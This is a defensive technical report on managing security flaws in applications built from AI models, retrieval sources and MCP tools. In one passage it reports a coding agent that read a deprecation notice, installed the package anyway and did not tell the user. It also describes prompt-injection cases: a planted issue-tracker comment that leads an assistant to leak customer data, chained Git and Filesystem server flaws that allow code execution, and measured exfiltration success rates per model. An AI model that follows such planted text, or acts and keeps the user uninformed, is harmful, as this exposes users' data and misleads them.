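# Managing security vulnerabilities in applications built from many AI models, document sources and tools

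## What these applications contain and what vulnerability management involves

A composed application is software that combines one or more AI models with retrieval sources and tools. A retrieval source is a document collection or feed from which the software fetches text to place in a model's input. A tool is a function that the model can call to read data or act on another system. Many customer-support assistants, coding assistants and search services are now built this way. Vulnerability management is the work of finding security flaws in software, deciding which of them matter, and getting them repaired or contained. Security teams developed its routines for ordinary programs, well before developers connected language models to databases.

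Chen, Ye and Wang (2025), in *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*, call much the same thing a "compound AI system" and write it as f(L, C, D), where L is the set of language models, C is the set of other parts attached to them, and D is the design that connects everything. Suppliers sell models and parts, but whoever puts the application together creates the design, and many of the problems start in that design.

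A component is any part of the application that can be changed separately, such as a model, document source, tool, filter, system prompt or library. A configuration is a specific choice of version or setting for every component.

### The support assistant

An imaginary software company runs an assistant that answers its customers' questions. Its engineers can build the assistant from these parts:

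| Part | Choices |
|---|---|
| Answering model | 4 candidate versions |
| Embedding model | 3 models |
| Document sources | 5 sets |
| Filter | 3 versions |
| System prompt | 4 versions |
| Tools that read outside text | web pages, inbound email, public issue tracker, uploaded files |
| Tools that read private data | customer records, billing, internal wiki |
| Tools that send data out | email, webhook (an automatic message to another system) |
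| Tools that do none of these | calculator, date converter, chart drawing |

Each of the 12 tools can be on or off. The product is modest by current standards, but it has nearly three million possible configurations.

### One request, from question to answer

A customer types a question: our March invoice shows two charges, is one of them a mistake?

The text arrives at the host, the program that runs the conversation and connects the other parts. The company writes the host and decides when to release new versions. The host first passes the text through the filter, which blocks or flags abusive input. A security supplier maintains the filter, and the company chooses which version to run.

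The next step is retrieval. Software has already cut the company's documents into short chunks, and an embedding model has turned each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. In the standard method that Chen and colleagues describe, the software also turns the question into a vector q. It scores each chunk by the cosine of the angle between q and the chunk's vector d, q·d / (|q| |d|), and selects the k chunks with the highest scores. For the question about the March invoice, these might be two paragraphs on how the company bills for extra seats.

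Several parties control this step. The embedding model's maker decides when to publish a replacement. The company decides when to adopt it, and must then recompute every vector, because vectors from different embedding models cannot be compared. The help-centre writers edit the documents whenever the product changes, and most of them would not realise that they are changing a component of the application.

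The host then builds the model's input by joining the system prompt (the company's standing instructions, which its support team edits), the definitions of whichever tools are on, the retrieved chunks and the customer's question. Whoever runs a tool writes its definition, which contains a name, a plain-language description and a formal list of the values the tool expects. The input is therefore a single run of text with at least four authors. An outside provider hosts the answering model. The company picks a version by name, but the provider decides what runs under that name and when to retire the version.

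The model can only produce output, so it cannot open an invoice itself. Instead, it writes a structured request that names the billing tool, a customer number and a month. The host checks whether to allow the request and, if it does, sends it on through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (November 2024) presented the standard as a way to avoid building a custom connection to every data source. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through the protocol. Here, the billing server receives the request, queries the database and returns two charges, one of them for ten seats that the customer added on 14 March.

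The company's own engineers maintain the billing server, but an outside firm runs the server that reads the public issue tracker. The firm can change that server at any time without touching the company's code. MCP's designers intended this. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) includes among its principles that servers and clients can evolve independently. A client is the part of the host that talks to one server.

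Finally, the host adds the billing result to the model's input and runs the model again. This time the model outputs the answer that the second charge was for the extra seats. The filter checks this answer before the customer sees it. A harder question might have needed several more tool calls.

The same Model Context Protocol design isolates servers from one another. Each server receives only the information it needs and cannot read the whole conversation or see into other servers. But this isolation ends at the model's input, where the host combines text from all the servers.

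### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted party that the model follows as if it were an instruction. Suppose another customer asks about a known bug, and the assistant fetches the bug's page from the public issue tracker, where anyone can comment. Someone has written a comment saying that assistants summarising the page should answer in limericks. If the customer gets a limerick, the injection has worked without anyone stealing a password or breaking into a server.

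*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the form's contents separate from the commands the database runs. A language model has no equivalent separation. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can lower the odds of a successful attack by marking outside text as data or training a model to give their own instructions priority, but David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. This argument is based on how current models work, not on a count of attacks, but it explains why better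 filters have not solved the problem.

A limerick is harmless, but a comment in the same place could ask for a customer's details and supply an address to send them to. The request can succeed only if the assistant also has a tool that reads customer records and a tool that sends data out. We call this a "combination flaw", meaning a vulnerability that exists, or becomes serious, only when two or more particular components are present together.

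Tool annotations are optional notes that describe a tool's behaviour. A Model Context Protocol blog post (2026) on these annotations describes a proposal to label tools by whether they read private data, are exposed to untrusted content, or can send data out of the application. The labels would be useful, but a dishonest tool author can write false ones. For that reason, the Model Context Protocol specification (2025) requires clients to distrust annotations unless they come from a trusted server.

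### The ordinary cycle

The security profession uses "vulnerability" broadly. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) adopt the definition of the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, where they worked. It covers conditions or behaviours that let someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. These include software defects, bad settings and unexpected interactions between systems.

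The *CSIRT Services Framework v2.0* from FIRST (the international Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams) lists six services for handling vulnerabilities. A CSIRT is a computer security incident response team. A traditional software flaw illustrates what each service does. Suppose the assistant's uploaded-files tool uses a library to read PDFs, and a malformed file makes the library write past the end of its allotted memory.

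Discovery can come from deliberate research, a public announcement, or the investigation of an attack. In this case, a student finds the flaw by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large amounts of malformed input until it breaks. During report intake, the receiving team acknowledges the student's report, sorts it roughly by urgency, and opens the attached PDF on an isolated machine because the file exploits the flaw. Analysis then traces the crash to its root cause, a missing length check, and produces a remedy.

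Coordination brings in the others who have to act, including the library's maintainers, the firms that ship it in their products, and perhaps a neutral coordinator such as CERT/CC. Disclosure means telling a party that did not already know about the flaw. FIRST points out that one case usually involves several disclosures, so the maintainers may hear months before the public does. By the time the public hears, the flaw will normally have a CVE identifier, a public number that identifies a specific flaw in a product, and a CVSS score, which rates its severity from 0 to 10. In the last step, response, the company searches its systems for affected versions of the library and installs the corrected one.

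People often use "vulnerability management" to mean only that last step, scanning and patching. FIRST treats that step as one of the six services and expects few teams to provide them all. The company behind the assistant, however, needs some ability to provide each one. CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* distinguishes the vendor of a product, the deployer who runs it and the integrator, and this company is all three.

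### Where the cycle comes under strain

Spring and colleagues applied this cycle to machine learning as a thought experiment. They asked what would happen if machine learning flaws received CVE identifiers, a question people still disagree on, and worked through all six services twice.

The first run concerned gradient descent, a standard method for training models. Attackers can craft inputs that make a classifier trained this way give wrong answers of their choosing. The discovery step needed little change, because academics were already publishing hundreds of such flaws. The later steps went badly. The researchers calculated a CVSS severity score of 10.0, the maximum, which they thought was probably unreasonable. Nobody owned gradient descent, no list existed of the products that used it, and no one knew how to fix the flaw.

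For the second run they chose individual trained models, using the example of a T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from two person-detection systems. A published model is at least a definite object with a version, and the advice could be more specific, such as using an infrared camera, which is harder to fool with a printed shirt. The flaw still had no patch. They called the changes "simultaneously minor and revolutionary" and recommended neither course.

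The paper is dated in one respect, since its worked examples are classifiers and not language models with tools, and it contains no measurements. Its strength is in exposing the assumptions behind the vulnerability management cycle. Those assumptions all hold for the PDF library, and Spring and colleagues cite a memory flaw in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, as the sort of case that existing arrangements handle well. The other parts of the assistant are harder to manage this way.

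If a scanner finds release 2.2.31 of the Apache web server, a simple lookup shows the known flaw and the need for a newer release. The names of the assistant's components don't support such a lookup, because what a component does or where it runs can change while its name stays the same. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a review of Model Context Protocol (MCP) security, describes one kind of silent change, in which a malicious update alters a tool's functions or description after a user has installed it. Names can also be ambiguous without any malicious change. The MCP specification calls only for tool names to be unique within a server, so two servers can each offer a tool called "search".

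MCP lets a server notify clients that its list of tools has changed. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, clients using the July 2026 version have to opt in to these notices and may keep working from a stored copy of the list. The notices cover only changes to the list, so a tool that keeps its definition but starts returning something different triggers no notice. The maintainers now give at least twelve months' warning before they remove a feature of the protocol, but that promise does not bind the people who run the servers.

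Coordination also assumes an identifiable owner. Gradient descent had no owner, whereas the assistant has many, and in the issue-tracker case each can truthfully reply that its component works as designed: the tracker displays comments, the records tool fetches records, and the email tool sends email. In the notation f(L, C, D), the flaw is in D, so the company is responsible for it. The Model Context Protocol architecture likewise makes the host responsible for enforcing security policy. Gaire and colleagues report that many vendors leave integrators or end users to harden MCP systems. Some of those users presumably don't know that they are responsible for this.

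An analyst normally confirms a vulnerability report by reproducing the failure. In *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software*, Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli (2024) argue that existing vulnerability databases suit static flaws in code and fit poorly with systems whose behaviour varies. They don't measure this, but a simple calculation shows why it matters. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach their goal under stated test conditions. Suppose an injection has a rate of 5 per cent and attempts are independent. An analyst who tries it 20 times has a 36 per cent chance (0.95 to the 20th power) of never seeing it succeed, and may well close the report. An attacker who tries it 100 times has a more than 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

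The least reliable assumption is that a patch will remove the cause. Spring and colleagues distinguish a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which leaves the flaw in place but reduces the harm. The fix for the PDF library is one length check. They wrote that researchers could not say which lines of code to change in a trained model, so any vulnerability identifier would stay open for an unknown length of time. Five years later, David C reached much the same conclusion about prompt injection.

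That leaves the company with compensating controls, which are restrictions that reduce the harm from a flaw it has not removed or cannot remove. For example, it might switch off outbound email whenever the issue-tracker tool is on. The model would still follow a planted comment, and customers could not get receipts by email during that time. If a flaw is neither fixed nor mitigated, FIRST has the team document it as an acceptable risk. David C adds that if a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the system may not be a good use for a language model.

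## Why the combinations cannot all be tested

### Counting the configurations

The company can choose the support assistant's answering model, embedding model, document set, filter and system prompt in 4 × 3 × 5 × 3 × 4 = 720 ways. Each of the 12 tools can be on or off, which gives 2^12 = 4,096 possible tool sets. Together, these choices give 720 × 4,096 = 2,949,120 configurations.

Suppose the company has 200 attack texts, such as planted comments and malicious emails, and tries each one ten times because the model's output varies. Testing every configuration would take about 5.9 billion runs. At one run per second, that would take about 187 years.

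A thousand machines in parallel would cut this to 68 days. At one US cent a run, the tests would cost about $59 million, which a rich enough company could in principle pay. But the results would go out of date quickly. A fifth answering model would add 737,280 configurations, and a thirteenth tool would double the total. If the provider changed the model behind one of the four existing names, a quarter of the results would be for a model the application no longer uses.

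The count is also too low. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic, 2026) defines a configuration as a choice of model for every role and a value for every parameter. The count leaves out some of the assistant's parameters, such as how many chunks to retrieve and how much randomness to allow in the model's choice of words. Three settings for each would raise the total to 26.5 million. The paper studies accuracy, speed and cost, but the number of configurations to test for security multiplies in the same way.

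The order of tool calls adds to the number of cases to test. A configuration determines which tools are available, but the model decides which ones to call and when. With all 12 tools on, the number of possible call sequences of length one to five is 12 + 12^2 + 12^3 + 12^4 + 12^5 = 271,452. The order matters for security because a planted comment can cause the assistant to send an email only if the assistant reads the comment first. Trying the 200 texts ten times on each sequence would take 17 years for this one configuration, even without varying the details the model fills in for each call, such as whose records to fetch.

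The company doesn't need to test every configuration, because it would never release most of them and many flaws depend on only two or three components. Testers can therefore use covering arrays, which are small sets of configurations that include every combination of a few components at a time. These can reduce millions of configurations to a manageable number, but some obstacles to testing would remain even if the assistant had only one configuration.

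### What more computing would not solve

The company chose its 200 attack texts, but an attacker can write anything. If a model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible comments of 20 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but nobody has a reliable way to pick out the dangerous ones without running them. Limiting the length of comments makes the number finite, but still too large to test.

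The count treated the five document sets as fixed, but they also change constantly, as help-centre writers edit their pages and strangers comment on the issue tracker. A test can't include a comment that someone plants after it runs. Harmless edits can also change the outcome, because a new paragraph about billing can push an old one out of the retrieved chunks and give the model different text.

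Ten runs per text are also too few. An injection with the 5 per cent success rate used earlier would fail all ten times in 60 per cent of tests, and the company would need 59 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it succeed at least once. The full test would then take about 1,100 years instead of 187. The company could make the model's choice of words less random, but each result would then apply only to the exact input tested, and the input changes with each customer's question.

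Finally, attackers adapt, and if the filter blocks one wording, they can try another. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* describes injections hidden in puzzles or role-play that a small filter model cannot decode but the larger model behind it can decode and follow. Even if the company adjusted its filter until all 200 texts failed, a 201st might still work.

### Why testing each part separately is not enough

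Testing the assistant's 31 parts separately, counting every version and every tool, would take far less work, but it can't establish that customer data never reaches a stranger. That depends on the path the data takes through several components, and components that are each safe alone can expose it when someone connects them. Separate testing does work for many other properties, such as whether a calculator adds correctly, which doesn't depend on which filter is on.

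Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves this with a small example. The model has a set of capabilities and a list of rules of the form (S, T). Once an application has every capability in S, it gains those in T. The closure cl(A) is everything an application can reach from a starting set A by applying the rules until nothing new appears. Take three capabilities, u1, u2 and f, where f is forbidden, and the single rule ({u1, u2}, {f}). Then:

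- cl({u1}) = {u1}, which is safe.
- cl({u2}) = {u2}, which is safe.
- cl({u1, u2}) = {u1, u2, f}, which is unsafe.

The rule for the planted comment that steals customer details has three conditions: reading outside text, reading customer records and sending email. No two of these are enough, so testing every pair of tools could miss the leak.

Spera calls the example intentionally minimal and acknowledges that security researchers have studied this sort of privilege escalation for decades. The application to AI agents is new, and Spera, who works at the company Minerva CQ, has filed a provisional patent for it. The proof shows that testing components separately can't guarantee the safety of the whole, but it doesn't show how often components that pass their own tests are unsafe together. Spera also examined 900 records of tool use from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6 per cent contained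 a step that needed several capabilities at once. Those records cover ordinary tasks, so the figure doesn't measure how often combinations are unsafe.

Computing a closure is quick even for a long list of rules. But somebody has to write the rules, so they don't cover a combination flaw that nobody has thought of. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) covers defences that might give stronger assurance, such as tracking where information flows and monitoring the application as it runs. The survey treats security guarantees for whole applications as the central open problem, because existing defences rarely compose and are hard to integrate with a model whose next step is unpredictable.

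A combination of components can also fail when one relies on an assumption that another makes false. This happened with two of the official MCP servers.

### The Git and Filesystem servers

Git is a program that records successive versions of the files in a folder, called a repository. The MCP server mcp-server-git lets a model use Git. In 2025, the security company Cyata found three flaws in this server, which it describes in *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*. An attacker could exploit all three through prompt injection.

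The first flaw was in the tool for creating repositories. According to GCVE's *mcp-server-git's unrestricted git_init tool allows repository creation at arbitrary filesystem locations* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, the tool accepted any location, so it could turn any folder the server could access into a repository. The server's other tools would then work on that folder.

Another flaw involved a setting that operators could use at startup, meant to confine the server to one repository. GCVE's *mcp-server-git has missing path validation when using --repository flag* (2025) explains that the server did not check later requests against this setting. The remaining flaw let an attacker overwrite files because two tools passed text to Git without checking whether Git would interpret it as an option, according to MITRE's record for CVE-2025-68144 (2025).

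With the Git server alone, an attacker could bring private files into the model's input and overwrite or delete files, but could not take control of the machine. The Filesystem server, an official MCP server that reads and writes files, could write a file containing commands, but the file would lack the permission an operating system requires to run it as a program.

Together, the two servers allowed an attacker to run commands on the user's machine. A repository's settings can name commands for Git to run during ordinary operations. This is reasonable if only a trusted person can edit the settings. But the Git server could create a repository in a folder that the Filesystem server could write to, so text from a stranger could determine the settings. Cyata adds that a code editor's built-in ability to write files would work as well as the Filesystem server and says, without giving figures,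 that most installations had at least one of the two.

The severity scores depend on who calculated them and with which version of CVSS:

| Identifier | Recorded effect | CVSS 4.0 | CVSS 3.1 | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68143 | Creates a repository in any reachable folder | 6.5, medium | 8.8, high | 2025.9.25 |
| CVE-2025-68144 | Overwrites files | 6.3, medium | 7.1, high | 2025.12.18 |
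| CVE-2025-68145 | Works outside the permitted repository | 6.4, medium | 9.1, critical | 2025.12.18 |

GitHub assigned the CVSS 4.0 scores. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) assigned the CVSS 3.1 scores for the first and third flaws, and the 7.1 score comes from *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), an entry by Croatia's computer emergency response team, CERT.hr. Much of the difference between the scores comes from how the scorers counted harm. CVSS 4.0 separates harm to the flawed component from harm to other systems, and GitHub recorded no harm to the Git server. The scorers using CVSS 3.1 counted the harm as direct.

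Press figures need checking against these records. The Hacker News, a security news site, reversed the official CVSS 4.0 scores, printing 6.4 for CVE-2025-68144 and 6.3 for CVE-2025-68145. The CVE records for the last two flaws list 2025.12.17 as the fixed version, but that version did not yet exist when GitHub published them. Cyata lists 2025.12.18, as does GitLab's advisory *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), which was updated three days after publication, so the later version is the safer minimum.

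Cyata's timeline runs for almost six months:

- **24 June 2025:** Cyata reported the unchecked paths and the way they exposed files. A day later, the report received the status "informative".
- **6 July:** Cyata sent a second report, which included the file overwriting and the code execution.
- **24 July:** Anthropic reopened the case, and it accepted the report on 10 September.
- **September:** Version 2025.9.25 removed the tool for creating repositories.
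- **17 December:** The three CVE records appeared, and the developers committed the remaining fixes. Version 2025.12.18 contained them.

None of the three official descriptions mentions the Filesystem server or code execution. A company that read only those descriptions would learn of three flaws in one server, but not of the danger of running it alongside another. The official records confirm the individual flaws, but the account of the combined effect comes from Cyata, which sells controls for AI agents and benefits from the attention.

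All three flaws were ordinary coding errors that thorough tests of the Git server alone could have found, but those tests would have missed how serious the flaws became in combination. Anthropic may also have missed this at first, since it reopened the case only after the second report, but Cyata does not give Anthropic's reasons. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Server-Git package* lists a later flaw, not covered by these repairs, that could let the server pick up files from outside the repository.

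### How common the ingredients are

One case can't show how often such combinations arise. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) searched 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers for ones that could help steal data by fetching outside text, reading private data or sending data out.

The researchers collected servers from three public directories and kept those they could install with a single standard command. They extracted each tool's name, description and list of inputs, and had a language model judge which of the three capabilities the tool had. Three people reviewed each judgement and settled disagreements by majority vote. This stage flagged 5,666 tools.

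A tool's description may be wrong, so the researchers also ran the flagged tools. A script operated Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and asked it to use each tool. Where they could, the researchers planted marked text and fake secrets to see whether the tool fetched, read or sent them. A language model examined the logs, and the three reviewers checked its conclusions. This confirmed 1,062 tools (8.7 per cent of the total) on 370 servers (27.2 per cent).

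These percentages do not measure how many tools are defective. An email tool counts because it can send email. What stands out is how rarely one tool or server has everything an attacker needs:

| Capability | Tools |
|---|---|
| Fetches outside text only | 472 |
| Reads private data only | 391 |
| Sends data out only | 180 |
| Two of the three | 17 |
| All three | 2 |

Only two servers offered all three capabilities. A reviewer checking one server at a time would find almost none that could carry out the whole theft, but an application that connected three of these servers might be able to.

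Judged against the reviewers' labels, about one in seven of the language model's flags in the first stage was wrong (85.5 per cent precision), and it missed 2 per cent of the tools that belonged (98.0 per cent recall). In the second stage, precision was 95.1 per cent and recall was 98.8 per cent. The reviewers' agreement with one another had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But the reviewers saw the model's reasoning before they decided, so their labels were not independent of its judgements, and the model's scores, recall especially, may be too high.

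The larger uncertainty comes from tools that the researchers couldn't run. About 30 per cent of the servers needed credentials that were hard to obtain, some needed a complex setup such as a database, and others failed. The drop from 5,666 tools to 1,062 therefore includes both tools that lacked the capability and tools that weren't properly tested, so the 8.7 per cent is probably an underestimate for this collection. The published breakdown of servers by capability also adds up to 368, not 370.

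Zhao and colleagues then built ten chains, each with one tool for each capability, and attacked each chain ten times. Nine chains leaked data at least once, but 36 of the 100 attacks succeeded overall. Successes per chain ranged from zero to eight. Cursor ran without human approval of tool calls, so these rates apply to fully automatic use.

A further experiment kept the tools the same and varied the model, the wording of the attack and the client (here, the program that hosts the model). GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each resisted all 75 attempts, while DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in most attempts. These rankings are dated because the developers have since released newer models. Even 75 failed attacks are consistent with a true success rate as high as about 4 per cent. The attackers also used three fixed wordings and did not adapt them.

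The attack failed all 15 times when GPT-4.1 ran in Cline, an assistant for the VS Code editor, but succeeded 9 times out of 15 when the same model ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The researchers emphasise that models behaved similarly across clients, and most of them did. But if a company had tested GPT-4.1 in Cline and then moved it to Codex, the test result would no longer have held, even with the same model, tools and attack texts.

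### Evidence from production incidents

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, studied what goes wrong in practice between components. They collected 150 incident reports, 97 from open-source projects and 53 from companies, and sorted them into 23 failure modes. The modes fall into five categories according to where the failure began:

| Category | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
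| Retrieval | 38 | The index no longer matches the embedding model |
| Generation | 31 | The model invents answers from irrelevant context |
| Tools | 29 | One slow tool holds up everything else |
| Orchestration | 28 | The application retries a failed step forever |
| Integration | 24 | Two components represent the same data differently |

Most of these incidents concern reliability. Three of the named modes clearly involve security: injected text in retrieved documents, manipulation of the context to get round safety measures, and tools that grant more permission than they should. Each accounts for 4 per cent of the incidents, 12 per cent in total. The published table groups eight of the 23 modes under "other", which make up another 16 per cent, so the security share of this collection is between 12 and 28 per cent.

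This is the share of sampled cases, not of all incidents. Paul and Nandy included a case only if someone had documented its root cause and either users had noticed the problem or it had set off an alert. A theft of customer records might go undetected and so be left out. Open-source projects also tend to handle security reports privately, so some would not appear in the public issue trackers that supplied much of the sample.

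The reliability failures have some bearing on security testing, though, because they show how long a broken combination can pass its checks. At one company, a scheduled job rebuilt the document index with a new embedding model while the software continued to encode questions with the old one. The retriever still returned the usual number of documents, but most were now irrelevant, and the answering model wrote fluent answers from them. Nobody investigated until a user complained nine days later. Across the collection, silent failures like this took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. A security test run before such a change would have covered a different application from the one in use afterward.

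The study's categories are more dependable than its exact percentages, because its company reports come from a small number of organisations and its open-source cases lean towards two popular frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex. One anecdote is also doubtful as told. Paul and Nandy attribute a failed comparison to a threshold that changed from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001, but standard double-precision arithmetic stores those as the same number.

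### The comparison with ordinary software

Nobody tests ordinary programs exhaustively either. A function that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible inputs, and a conventional program with 12 on-off settings has 4,096 combinations, as many as the assistant's tools have. Conventional components also fail in combination, as Spera acknowledges.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) shows that no algorithm can decide, for every agent with a tool that can run any program, whether the agent is safe. The paper considers an agent that runs a program p on an input x and, if p finishes, runs a dangerous program q. The agent is dangerous on exactly those inputs for which p finishes, so checking its safety requires knowing whether p finishes. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve for every program and input. If memory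 and running time are limited, the safety question can be answered in principle, but it is PSPACE-complete, which means that no known method stays fast as the agent grows.

The same proof technique applies to ordinary programs, and Franco and Gershenson rely on Rice's theorem, which rules out a general test for any non-trivial property of what programs compute. Their result is also less relevant to the support assistant, which has no tool for running arbitrary programs. The result rules out perfect prediction, but a host could still avoid running q by refusing to run any program, although it would then reject harmless programs too.

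So the objection is right about exhaustive testing, and the differences lie in the methods engineers use instead. One method is to group inputs that the program treats alike. If the code rejects names longer than 100 characters, a tester can read that line, try names of 99, 100 and 101 characters, and reasonably trust the rest. A language model has no such line to read, so nobody could have worked out by inspecting GPT-4.1 how often it would leak data when Zhao and colleagues tested it in Codex. It did so in four of five attempts with each of two plain wordings, and in one of five when the researchers encoded the instructions.

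Engineers can also rule out a whole class of attacks by design, as parameterised queries do for SQL injection. David C's NCSC post gives another example, Memory Tagging Extension, a feature of ARM processors that labels memory by its purpose and enforces the separation. With protections like these, testers do not have to find every malicious input, but language models have no equivalent protection against prompt injection.

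The order of calls also differs. In a conventional program, developers specify which part may call which, and a reviewer can trace the paths. In the assistant, the model chooses the path based on the text it receives, and some of that text comes from strangers. Silent changes are less new, because conventional applications also depend on remote services that can change without notice. But a change to the answering model can alter how the application interprets its instructions, which is unlikely with a change to a conventional payment service.

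The host is still an ordinary program, so the older methods work on it. For example, the company could add a rule to the host that blocks all outbound messages once text from the issue tracker has entered a conversation. A reviewer can check that code once, and the result holds for any answering model, filter or system prompt, provided the company knows which of its tools can send messages.

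## Keeping an inventory that matches what is running

When someone reports a flaw in an MCP server, the company needs to know quickly whether the support assistant uses that server, in which version, and alongside which other tools. A list that someone wrote at launch will not be reliable for long, because outside parties change many of the components without telling the company. Keeping the list accurate takes five steps:

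1. Discover every component the application uses.
2. Record what each one is, who controls it and what it can reach.
3. Pin each component to an exact version where possible.
4. Compare the record with the running system.
5. Alert someone when the two differ.

### Discovering the components

The host's configuration file lists the MCP servers it connects to, and package files list most of the libraries, but neither is a complete inventory. Outbound network connections reveal unrecorded model providers and remote servers, invoices and access keys reveal paid services that people forgot about, and the document index shows which folders feed it. Anything that appears in one of these sources but not in the others needs an explanation.

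Coding agents, which write and install software for developers, have made unrecorded components more likely. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* describes research by Glow Labs, part of a security company, into transcripts of real coding sessions. When a developer asked for a GitHub server, for example, the agent chose an abandoned reference server from Anthropic over the one that GitHub maintains. The agent appeared to have taken the old name from its model's training data in 98 per cent of the sessions studied, while in the rest the user had asked for the old package by name.

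Glow Labs looked only at sessions in which an agent installed or suggested an abandoned server, so the 98 per cent isn't the rate at which agents make this mistake. The packages have been downloaded more than 17.3 million times since July 2025, but this isn't the number of users, since one machine can download a package many times. Glow also has a commercial interest, because one remedy it proposes is for security companies to check an agent's actions before they run.

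Existing controls miss these servers because the agent starts them with npx, a command that downloads and runs a package in one step. The servers therefore appear in neither a package file nor the inventory of installed software, and to monitoring software they look like a trusted program running a public package. Glow Labs found four high-severity flaws in the abandoned servers. None has a CVE identifier, so a scanner that looks up CVEs would miss them. One flaw, in a server that operates a web browser, lets a prompt injection run any command on the machine. The server's maintainers replied that they had archived it in May 2025 and would not fix the flaw.

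The support assistant doesn't install its own tools, but the engineers who build it may use agents that install tools themselves. The company should search developers' machines as well as its own servers for MCP configuration files, and check whether the owner of each package listed in them has marked it as deprecated (no longer recommended). Telling the agent to check is not enough, since in one session an agent looked up a package, received the deprecation notice, and installed the package anyway without telling the user.

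### What to record

Several entries below use a digest, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing one character of the file changes the digest, so comparing two digests shows whether two files are identical.

| Component | What to record | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Answering model | Provider, exact snapshot name, settings, retirement date | Provider |
| Embedding model and index | Model version, date of the index build, chunk size and count | Model's maker, company |
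| Document source | Location, everyone who can write to it, date and digest of the last snapshot | Its writers, sometimes the public |
| Tool | Digest of the definition, server version, endpoint host, permissions | Server's operator |
| System prompt | Digest, last editor, who approved it | Support team |
| Filter | Version and thresholds | Security supplier, company |
| Library | Package version and digest | Maintainers |

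The endpoint host is the network address that receives a tool's requests. The record should also show which of the three capabilities needed for data theft each tool has. The list of writers shows who could plant a prompt injection. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) also suggests recording where a human must approve an action and which logs exist, so a reviewer can tell in advance whether investigators could reconstruct an incident.

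A shortened record for one release of the assistant might look like this, with invented values:

```
release: 2026-10-05.2
answering model: model-b-2026-06-12, Provider A
  digest of weights: unknown (provider does not publish it)
  retirement date: 2027-06-12
embedding model: embed-2
index: built 2026-10-04 with embed-2, 18,204 chunks
document source: help centre
  writers: 14 support staff
  snapshot: 2026-10-04, digest 9be2...
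tool: issue tracker
  outside text: yes   private data: no   sends out: no
  host: tracker.example.com
  definition digest: c77f...
  server version: 3.2 (operator's claim, not verified)
tool: customer records
  outside text: no   private data: yes   sends out: no
  permission: read only, current customer only
system prompt: version 4, digest 08da...
filter: version 3
rule: outbound email off while issue tracker is on
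```

Writing "unknown" in an inventory is more useful than leaving a blank, which could also mean that somebody forgot. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 other agencies recommend in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) that whoever writes an SBOM state whether missing information is unknown or deliberately withheld.

### Standard formats and government guidance

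The company can keep this record as an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the models, data, tools and software in an application, with their versions and origins. Its customers' security software couldn't read the same record in a spreadsheet. An AI bill of materials extends the software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the components of ordinary programs. CISA names two widely used formats, CycloneDX and SPDX. According to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025), the two have comparable core capabilities, and organisations usually choose between them based on their own priorities.

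| | CycloneDX | SPDX |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainer | OWASP, a software security foundation | Linux Foundation |
| Formal standard | ECMA-424 | ISO/IEC 5962:2021 |
| AI coverage | Models and services | Models and datasets, since version 3.0 |
| Next version | 2.0, due in autumn 2026 | 3.1, in testing since January 2026 |
| Agents and their tools | Planned for 2.0 | On the roadmap |

The planned CycloneDX release looks more promising for the support assistant. OWASP's *CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon* describes planned fields for declared behaviour (what an agent may do, which tools it may call and where a human must approve) and for observed behaviour (what the delivered system does). A reviewer could compare the two. The agent may produce the observed record itself, so OWASP expects a test suite or independent assessor to verify it. Formal approval of v2.0 should follow in December. OWASP's *CycloneDX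 v1.7 released* describes the previous release, which concentrated on cryptography, intellectual property and control over distribution.

SPDX 3.1 adds a profile (a set of fields for one purpose) for cloud services, which suits a hosted model better than a format designed for installed packages. But SPDX (2026) warns that features may change before the final version, and *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) lists security for AI agents among the work still to come. *AIGen* (D'Amici, 2026) finds that few tools can generate a compliant AI bill of materials automatically, although D'Amici is presenting one such tool and has a reason to emphasise the shortage.

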